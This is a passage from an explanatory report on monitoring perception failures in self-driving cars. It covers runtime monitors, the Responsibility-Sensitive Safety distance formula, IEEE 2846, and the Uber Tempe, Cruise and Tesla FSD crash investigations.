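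Jackson and colleagues want the sensor to sign its data cryptographically, so that a faulty or malicious controller can select readings but not invent them. They implemented signatures for a camera system that follows lanes. They did not implement them for the lidar, but measured that signing and checking 100 points takes 1.4 milliseconds with a simple method.

A signature proves where a reading came from but doesn't prove that the reading is correct. If fog makes the lidar overestimate distances, the sensor will sign the wrong distances and the checker will accept them. The designer therefore still has to trust the sensors, as well as the brakes and steering. The lidar certificate also includes the lane's position and the maximum gap size, so something else has to ensure those values are right. Even a correct certificate doesn't rule out a tall, thin pole between two columns of points.

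### Judging an error by its consequences

A car that fails to notice a vehicle parked far from its path is in no danger, so stopping for every perception error would be impractical. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compare camera and lidar detections only inside a zone that depends on the car's speed and steering. They tried this on a model car in a laboratory.

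A more precise approach takes the car's plan into account. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) starts with a perception error detected by another monitor, constructs a plausible alternative scene, and calculates how much riskier the car's plan is in that scene. On recorded driving data, its F1 score was twice that of the best competing method. The F1 score combines the share of dangerous cases found with the share of alarms that were correct.

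Such calculations can be too slow for a moving car, so *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network that approximates them 42 times a second. To make training examples, the researchers deleted a vehicle from a recorded scene, planned a path without it, and scored that path with the vehicle put back. The network had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%. It can also suggest a safer path. But it needs another monitor to report that a vehicle is missing and roughly where it is, and its error rates don't include vehicles that monitor fails to report.

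Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, use a fixed rule instead. Their system, FAME, turns safety requirements into formulas about signals over time and generates a monitor from each formula. In their test, any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m had to be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The rule uses distance as a proxy for danger and doesn't account for the car's plan.

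FAME was tested on a standard object detector in 100 difficult simulated scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 scenes, the detector broke the rule that FAME was built to check and gave no sign of trouble. FAME detected 29 of these failures, or 93.5%, but with only 31 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The high detection rate is also less surprising than it first seems, because the failures were violations of the rule FAME checks rather than collisions.

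### Missed violations, late warnings and false alarms

In the two failures that FAME missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so it did not cover these cases. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a pedestrian must never be labeled a statue. This rule is useful for testing in a simulator, where each object's true class is known, but on the road the monitor would need an independent way to recognize the pedestrian.

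Any monitor's output depends only on the data it receives. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce identical data, the monitor must either raise a false alarm in the safe situation or stay silent in the dangerous one. Better software cannot fix this, though another sensor might. The monitor synthesized for TaxiNet also has this weakness, for example in a gust of wind.

A correct alarm can also come too late. In the truck simulation, the car's default speed was 25 mph (11 m/s), so a four-second warning came about 45 m from the truck, which was probably early enough. The braking car in the first section travels at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop, so a warning at the same distance would leave it a quarter of a second to react. In some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the alert came immediately before impact.

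Making a monitor more sensitive usually gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% per scene. If the true rate were 3.6% and one scene in 1,000 contained a dangerous failure, 1,000 scenes would produce about 36 false alarms and one real alarm. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half the alarms would be false. False alarms matter because braking hard on a clear highway can cause a crash.

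### What the machine can do after an alarm

The simplest response is to stop. In the camera system of Jackson and colleagues, the checker orders a stop if it rejects a certificate or receives none for 0.8 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 16 m in that time. Stopping works for a slow robot in a warehouse, but as Aslam and colleagues point out, a car at high speed on a highway may not be able to reach a safe state immediately. If it has no driver to take over, it has to keep driving safely with whatever still works.

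According to Yang and Wang, the car can either continue with reduced performance, for instance by slowing down and leaving a larger gap, or switch to a backup. Aircraft already have such backups. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

A backup controller is only useful if it takes over while it can still keep the machine safe. Designers therefore calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always do this, and have the machine switch to the backup at the region's boundary. But the machine has to estimate whether it is still inside the region. If the backup and the switching decision rely on the perception channel that has just failed, its errors affect them too.

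The right response also depends on what went wrong. An underwater vehicle with a stuck fin may locate the pipeline accurately but be unable to turn away in time. In murky water it can still turn, but may be unable to determine which way to go. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest that the separate confidences could help identify the cause, but leave open how the vehicle should then choose between restoring its confidence and abandoning the mission.

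## A mathematical rule for self-driving cars and the sensing it needs

An alarm helps a car only if the car still has room to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules about how much room to keep. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

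RSS guarantees that the car will never cause a crash, provided other road users stay within certain limits. The car can still be hit. If it has traffic on all sides, it can't escape a neighboring car that swerves into it, and it could only avoid that risk by staying parked. RSS is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this duty into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see well, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. They also prove that if all road users followed the rules, nobody would collide.

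### The safe following distance

The first rule needs a definition of a safe gap. A car follows another in a single lane, and the leader suddenly brakes. In the worst case, the follower is accelerating at that moment, continues to accelerate until it reacts, and then brakes only moderately. If v is the follower's speed and w the leader's, the smallest safe gap is

> d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B),

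or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the follower's response time, a is the most it accelerates during that time, b is the least it brakes afterward, and B is the most the leader brakes.

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it reacts. Its speed is then v + aρ, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The last term is the leader's own stopping distance, which the follower can subtract because the leader also moves forward while it brakes. For two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² by the follower and 8 m/s² by the leader, the terms are:

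| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at the original speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 m |
| Follower brakes from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² / (2 × 4) | 57.8 m |
| Leader brakes from 20 m/s | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| Safe gap | | 43.2 m |

This is a gap of about 2.2 seconds, slightly more than the two-second rule of thumb.

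The car may make any manoeuvre while the gap is larger than d. Once the gap becomes too small, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof works by induction. The gap is safe when the car starts driving, and each time it becomes unsafe, the required response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the following rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

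The follower can't determine how hard the leader can brake. If B is 10 m/s², the figure in a German regulation on automated vehicles, the safe gap grows to 48.2 m. With no limit on B, the follower would have to treat every leader as stationary and stay 68.2 m behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the cars could crash if the leader brakes harder than B, and they want regulators to choose B.

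The proof also assumes that the leader brakes harder than the follower. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula can fail when the follower brakes harder. If the two braking figures in the example are swapped, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the follower needs less distance to stop than the leader. But the follower starts braking half a second after the leader, so it would hit the leader while both were still moving unless the gap was at least 2.4 m. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for this case.

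### A leader slower than the sensor reports

The formula uses the leader's speed, which the follower has to measure. Suppose the leader is driving at 18 m/s but the follower's sensor reports 20 m/s. The follower keeps a gap of 43.2 m, which is what the formula requires for the reported speed. But a leader at 18 m/s can stop in 20.25 m instead of 25 m, so the safe gap is 47.9 m. The follower is 4.75 m too close even though it is obeying the rule.

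If the leader now brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does the worst the rule permits, the follower hits the leader at √(2 × 4 × 4.75), or about 6.2 m/s. But if the follower just holds its speed during the response time, it stops with 3.4 m to spare. As with the braking car in fog, caution in one assumption can make up for an error in another.

An error of 1 m/s in the leader's speed changes the required gap by about 2.5 m. A 1 m/s error in the follower's own speed changes it by more than twice as much, since a car actually driving at 21 m/s needs 49.2 m. The sensing specification therefore needs error bounds for both speeds as well as the distance. If the designer knows these bounds, the car can use the worst-case value of each quantity. With errors of up to 2 m/s in the leader's speed and 3 m in the distance, it would keep a measured gap of 50.9 m.

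*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) suggests a margin of this kind but leaves perception errors out of its proofs. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version called PURSS that accounts for perception uncertainty. Its perception software reports a set of possible scenes and a confidence that the true scene is among them. If the car chooses an action that is safe in every scene in the set, this confidence is a lower bound on the probability that the action is safe.

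Koopman and colleagues doubt that such bounds can preserve the proof. Any series of readings has a small chance of being badly wrong, and using a "worst case" that is only probably the worst case hides this problem without solving it. They also worry about the car's own brakes. If a wet road halves the follower's braking to 2 m/s² while the leader's tires still grip, the safe gap is 101 m. A car that always allowed for this would be so cautious that few people would want to use it.

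Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into small regions, such as dry flat road or icy hill, and prove safety separately in each. This makes the proofs cleaner but shifts the uncertainty to whether the car has picked the right region, which still requires it to recognize conditions such as ice.

### Which perception errors count

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their rules concern what they call nominal safety, meaning whether the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work without error. They treat sensing separately and list four kinds of mistake: missing an object, detecting one that isn't there, mismeasuring an object's position or speed, and misinterpreting an object, for instance by confusing a red light with a green one.

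A mistake is safety-critical if it changes whether the car judges the situation to be dangerous. A safety-critical miss makes the car judge a dangerous situation to be safe, while a safety-critical ghost does the reverse, which matters if the car brakes hard at high speed with another car close behind. The wrong speed in the example is therefore a safety-critical miss, even though the sensor detected the car ahead.

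They expect reasonable measurement errors to cause few such misses, because a car that drives comfortably usually keeps much more than the minimum gap. At 50 m, the 2 m/s error would be harmless. But the rules allow another driver to cut in at exactly the minimum distance, which removes the extra margin.

The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. If a sensor misplaces a stationary car 150 m ahead by 5 m, the relative error is only 3.3%. But if the error is sideways, it can determine whether the car appears to be on the shoulder or in the lane. If the car is in the lane, a vehicle approaching at 30 m/s has to start braking at 3 m/s² immediately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position in lane widths.

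Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye estimate how often such errors lead to crashes (*MTBF Model for AVs*, 2022; MTBF stands for mean time between failures). They multiply the rate of relevant perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a collision. Using recordings of German highway traffic, they conclude that a car needs fewer than one relevant error in 100,000 hours to average a million hours between collisions.

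The multiplication assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in others, although heavy rain could make both errors and dangerous situations more likely. Oboril and colleagues' highway figure covers only undetected objects, because they consider speed and distance errors negligible by comparison. Their rule for counting errors in car-following compares the perceived distance with the true distance, so it would not count the error in the example above, where the distance is right but the speed is wrong.

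### Three sensing systems and a vote

Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Test driving would have to cover around 30 billion miles to demonstrate a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the software.

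The proposed alternative is to build three sensing systems on different technologies and combine their outputs by majority vote. The car treats a situation as safe only if at least two systems classify it as safe, so it overlooks a danger only if at least two miss it together. If each system misses a danger with probability p per hour, independently of the others, the probability that a given pair both miss it is p². There are three pairs, so the total is at most 3p². Ghosts add the same amount, raising the bound to 6p². For p = 1 in 100,000, this is 0.6 in a billion per hour. About 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough to test each system, instead of a billion hours for the whole car.

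How often two systems fail together depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose each system fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If 1% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often. In the example of the two sonars in murky water, a shared cause only roughly tripled the rate of joint failure, because individual failures were much more common.

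Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow some dependence between the systems. They let the joint failure rate be c times the product of the individual rates, which makes the total 6cp². But if p is 1 in 100,000, the car meets the target only if c is at most about 1.7. When one system misses a danger, the chance that a second misses it too must then be less than 1 in 60,000. To check this by driving, engineers would need about 60,000 failures of one system, which would take 6 billion hours to collect. The saving in test hours therefore comes from assuming independence, and testing the systems separately provides no evidence for that assumption.

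The evidence has to come from physics, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer a physical argument. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, so the two wouldn't make the same mistake. The lidar's false detections would also make the car slow down.

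This is plausible for radar and cameras. It is less plausible for lidar, because the fog-chamber tests in the first section found that lidar distance errors grow as visibility falls, and an overestimated distance counts as a miss. Those tests don't show how often a lidar and a camera miss the same object, but a value of c below 1.7 allows almost no shared failures.

The vote also can't correct an error in the rule's own parameters. To report whether the situation is dangerous, each system needs a figure for the car's braking. If all three use 4 m/s² on an icy road, they will all give the same wrong answer.

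The testing plan has another weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would test the systems on recordings of human drivers, because data from their own car would go out of date whenever its driving software changed. They argue that any reasonable way of driving has only a minor effect on the sensor data, and that engineers can correct for it. But for the robots that chose their own paths among chairs, the choice of path affected the data enough to require a different calibration method.

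### Road users the car can't see

Even a perfect sensor can't detect a child behind a parked van, so RSS has the car plan for hidden road users, except in situations that RSS classifies as unreasonable. Without that exception, the car would have to assume that every hidden spot contains a road user moving at the worst possible speed. It could then never pull out past a building, because a fast enough vehicle might always be approaching out of sight.

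One exception is that the car may assume hidden road users stay below a certain speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. It can then approach a blind junction slowly enough to be safe from any vehicle that stays below that speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the child behind the van, letting the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly enter its path.

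A calculation shows how much this assumption matters. At 10 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², a car needs 17.5 m to stop. If a child steps out 8 m ahead, the car hits the child at 8.7 m/s. To stop in time, it would have to pass the van at no more than 6.2 m/s (22 km/h). Many careful drivers slow down like this on streets where children play, and a regulator could require it by setting stricter limits there.

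The other exception concerns vehicles that the leader hides from the follower's view. On a highway, the leader may swerve at the last moment around a stopped car, leaving the follower too little room to stop. Always allowing for this at 30 m/s would mean staying at least 45 m behind, even with very strong brakes, and highway traffic often runs closer. RSS lets the follower assume that the leader has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If the leader hasn't, the follower may hit the stopped car without having broken any rule. The leader did break a rule but wasn't part of the collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that nobody may be clearly responsible. Because their guarantee covers only who causes a crash, this collision doesn't violate it.

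### What IEEE 2846 requires

Mobileye's rules are one of several models for safe driving, all of which need assumptions about other people. IEEE, an engineering association, issued a standard for these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. In an overview of the final draft, IEEE (2022) explains that developers must consider a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behavior of other road users. Behavior is reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate.

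The standard goes through common scenarios and lists the quantities that need a limit in each. For a car following another vehicle, the list includes the lead vehicle's maximum braking, B in the RSS formula. For a pedestrian crossing the road, it includes the pedestrian's speed and how quickly they can change direction. At an intersection with a blocked view, developers have to make assumptions about road users who may be hidden.

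The overview gives these limits as symbols and does not assign them values, which are hard to choose. In the studies the working group reviewed, maximum pedestrian speeds ranged from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, about as fast as the best sprinters. A newer document, IEEE 3321 from April 2025, offers methods for choosing and checking values. In May 2026, IEEE announced an amendment, 2846a, that covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user.

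The original standard and the amendment both exclude perception errors, so a developer can comply by considering how hard the car ahead might brake, without stating how accurately the developer's car must measure its speed. IEEE also warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios. Excluding perception errors is defensible, since all manufacturers face the same human behavior but use different sensors, though it leaves each developer to write its own sensing assumptions.

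### Writing the sensing requirement as a contract

In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote such assumptions for InterFuser, an existing AI driver, and tested them in the driving simulator CARLA. InterFuser drove on a three-lane highway with two other cars. The researchers generated 144 traffic situations and ran each in two kinds of weather. Of the 288 runs, 62 ended in a crash.

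The top-level contract says that the car never hits a vehicle in front of it. Below it are contracts for the parts:

- Perception must place every vehicle in the correct lane and no more than 2 m farther away than it is. (The printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, but the safety argument needs this version.)
- Control must brake whenever the estimated distance, minus 2 m, is within the car's braking distance plus 1 m.
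- The surroundings must obey certain physical and traffic limits.

Verification software checks whether the contracts for the parts together imply the top-level one. If they don't, at least one is too weak. Goyal and colleagues then check every contract against the simulator's records, which include the true positions. If acceptable behavior violates a contract, the contract is too strong. They alternated between the two checks.

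The software found one weakness in the assumptions about the surroundings. The model advances in steps of one second, and a car that was not in danger at one step could already be too close to stop at the next. Goyal and colleagues added an assumption that such jumps don't happen. In the simulator, 146 of the 288 runs violated the environment contract that contains this assumption, typically because another car cut in. They kept the assumption anyway, arguing that other drivers shouldn't cut in so closely.

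The researchers also had to adapt the perception contract to InterFuser. The first version treated each car as a point, which made no sense for a vehicle straddling two lanes, so they rewrote it for the corners of the boxes that InterFuser draws around vehicles. They also stopped counting vehicles more than 20 m away, because InterFuser detects nothing beyond that distance. This avoids penalizing the software for missing vehicles outside its range, but at the assumed braking of 4.6 m/s², a car faster than 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) needs more than 20 m to stop. The model in the proof has no such range limit.

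Perception violated its contract in 169 runs, most of which did not end in a crash. To find the causes of the crashes, Goyal and colleagues looked only at the unbroken stretch of danger immediately before each one. Perception violated its contract in 58 of the 62 stretches, control did in 52, and both did in 51. In 45 stretches, the component that applies the brakes didn't apply them even though InterFuser's own planner had detected danger. Better perception alone would therefore probably not have prevented all these crashes. They don't report how often the same violations occurred in dangerous stretches that ended safely, so we can't tell from these counts how much each violation raised the risk.

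They found no violations of the environment contracts in these stretches and concluded that their assumptions about the surroundings were correct. But the assumption about sudden jumps applies only while the car is not yet in danger, so nothing there could have violated it. A cut-in that created the danger would come just before the stretch began. The car had enough room to stop at some point during the stretch in only one of the 62 crashes. Close cut-ins could explain this, and so could the 20 m limit, because a fast car is already too close to stop by the time a stationary vehicle counts as being ahead.

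## Crashes in which the car misread the road

After a crash on a real road, investigators have to work out what was there and compare it with what the software registered. They can't look up the true position of every vehicle, as researchers can in a simulator.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

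The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its log shows no sensor failure. The road was dry and had street lighting. The woman was pushing a bicycle from the left toward the car's lane, at a place with no crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table is based on the log that NTSB investigators examined, and its distances are approximate, calculated mostly from the car's recorded speeds.

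| Seconds before impact | Distance | Software's classification | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph (20 m/s) |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Unknown object | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating | Planned to slow for a right turn ahead |
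| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors kept detecting her, but the software misinterpreted what they detected. It predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, and whenever the class changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. A single position isn't enough to calculate a speed or direction, so the software usually treated a newly classified object as stationary. If the class then stayed the same, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Neither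 prediction had her crossing the road. The plan to pass her on the right would have steered the car in the direction she was walking.

The path prediction therefore relied on a channel assumption that an object would keep the same class. The design also left out pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, which amounts to an assumption about people rather than sensors. Both assumptions were false that evening. A monitor that compared successive outputs could have detected the first violation early by flagging the change from vehicle to bicycle.

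The car could still have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.5 seconds before the impact. It was then about 48 m from the point of impact and needed about 42 m to stop, even with its software limiting braking to 7 m/s² and increasing the braking force only gradually. By the time the software detected an emergency, only 22 m remained.

The car then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s).

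The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, so the real system might have done worse.

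Uber's last safeguard was the operator, who had been told to watch the road and keep her hands just above the steering wheel. She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. The NTSB called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

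They also criticized Uber, which had video of its operators but rarely checked it. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported.

Uber's test cars had driven the same 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, none of which involved the car hitting a pedestrian. But that record could not show how the software would handle a pedestrian it kept reclassifying.

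After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. The company also let the software brake hard to make a crash less severe, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in each car. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible because the lidar had detected the woman by then.

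### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman in the lane next to a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The collision happened about one car length ahead of the taxi and threw her into its path, according to Carrier Management (2024). The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started moving again with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 m), according to Luu's notes on the official report. She survived with injuries.

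Cruise commissioned that report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Koopman (2024), who used both parts to reconstruct the events, the technical part is 86 pages long, with some passages removed.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Because of these errors, the car drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

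Driving on after a collision can be reasonable, for example to clear the road after a minor scrape with another car, but it is safe only if nobody is under the vehicle. The software's choice between stopping and driving on therefore relied on the assumption that it had correctly perceived what the car had hit and where that person was now. In this crash, a perception error led the car to drive on, which caused further injury.

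None of the five RSS rules in the previous section covers this situation, because they are about avoiding collisions. A human driver could have gotten out and looked. A simple rule for the car would be to stay put after any contact that might involve a person until a human has checked. It would sometimes block traffic unnecessarily, but it would rely much less on the sensors.

On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise acknowledged in a statement that one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Regulators depend on such disclosures because the company holds the recordings from its cars.

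### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. Tesla used to combine cameras with radar, but in mid-2021 it began to switch to cameras alone. For the switch, it developed what NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, calls a degradation detection system, and sent it to cars as a software update. FSD relies on the assumption that its cameras can see the road well enough. The degradation detection system monitors that assumption and should warn the driver when it doesn't hold.

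In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation, PE24031, into about 2.4 million Teslas. The agency had four reports of crashes in which FSD was on and the car had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It described the possible defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. It also changed its description of the possible defect to a failure of the monitor to detect impaired visibility and warn the driver appropriately. This shifts attention from how FSD drives in fog to whether it warns the driver in time when it can't handle the conditions.

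By then the agency had counted nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian and another that caused an injury. The pedestrian was Johna Story, aged 71. In November 2023, several cars had crashed on an Arizona highway in blinding sun glare, and she got out of her car to help direct traffic around them. A Tesla Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Her daughter sued Tesla, which settled on undisclosed terms, so the settlement doesn't establish what caused the crash.

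NHTSA has published less about what the software registered in each crash than the NTSB did for Tempe. The agency's summaries give this general picture:

| What was there | What the system registered | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Glare, fog or dust that impaired the cameras | In some crashes, no sign of impaired visibility | Gave no timely warning |
| The same conditions | In others, impaired visibility, but only late | Alerted the driver immediately before the crash |
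| A vehicle ahead, in further crashes found in Tesla's responses | Lost track of it or never detected it | Gave no alert, or one too late for the driver to react |

These are NHTSA's findings about the crashes it reviewed. The agency says the data "raise concerns" about a defect, but it has not concluded that the cars have one. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that the agency must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall.

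The last row of the table is important because there were two ways to detect a problem. The monitor could have detected the glare, or another check could have flagged that a vehicle had vanished from the scene without leaving the road.

### The update that might have helped in three crashes

Tesla reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, under an order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. NHTSA has not said that the crash prompted the update, though the dates suggest a connection.

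Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and told the agency that the update might have affected three of them if it had been on the cars. "Affected" could mean an earlier warning or a slower impact rather than no crash. Tesla's analysis gives no reason to think the update would have helped in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about the monitor both before and after the update, and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

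The company says it has also improved the cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If this works, the channel assumption will hold more often, whereas a better monitor helps only when the assumption fails. The claim, as NHTSA reports it, is about glare and doesn't address how the cameras perform in fog or dust.

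### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, requires Tesla to state separately how long the system takes to recognize an obscured area after it comes into view and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Tesla must also give the time from recognition to the decision whether FSD stays on, and from the alert to FSD switching off.

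The braking car in the first section needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose its software takes 2 seconds to recognize fog and alert the driver, who then takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. The car travels 70 m during these delays, so it must be at least 110 m from a hidden obstacle when the fog comes into view to stop in time.

The monitor also has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle appears. If fog hides everything beyond 50 m, even an alert given the instant an obstacle becomes visible leaves the driver only 20 m to brake after reacting.

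The same request also covers conditions the system cannot recognize at all. Tesla can measure a delay whenever the system eventually raised an alert, but finding the conditions the system misses is harder because it requires an independent record of visibility, such as people labeling the video afterward. In its earlier responses, Tesla described limitations in its data and labeling that prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes in a uniform way.

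NHTSA excludes conditions that a car's own equipment can overcome, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights. It asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from that in ideal conditions. These figures would come close to a written channel assumption for FSD's cameras. A designer could use them to calculate how slowly a car must drive in fog.

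Other requests concern what makes the monitor raise an alert. Tesla has to give the threshold it uses and count the monitor's correct alerts, missed problems and false alarms. It must also describe the changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and say whether they caused the system to miss more real problems. Uber's one-second delay was a response to the same trade-off between false alarms and missed problems.

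In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the letter asks for the reasons and any safety tests. A driver who is looking at something else is probably more likely to miss a silent yellow message. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as drivers ignoring a loud warning that came too often, but its reasons aren't public.

NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency writes that the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, and the title alone isn't enough to draw conclusions about Tesla's decision to drop radar.

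Tesla's answers were originally due on August 12. On August 6, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those about individual crashes, the radar document and the reduction of false alarms. Answers about delays and unrecognizable conditions were still due on August 12. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall, closed the investigation or published Tesla's answers. Much of the detail may stay private, since Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covered parts of its responses to the preliminary investigation.

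### The driver as fallback

Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive itself and that drivers must always be ready to intervene, according to an Associated Press report quoted in AZ Bike Law's *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*. Tesla's owner's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. On this view, the safety guarantee for the whole system never depended on the cameras alone, because a driver who can't see the road should slow down whether or not an alert appears.

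This argument is partly right, since drivers can usually see fog and dust, but they can't see how much these degrade the camera images. Glare may blind a camera while the driver, sitting elsewhere and perhaps wearing sunglasses, sees well enough to assume that the cameras are unaffected. In the July letter, NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening. Low sun can also blind the driver and the cameras at the same time, so the driver is not an independent backup.

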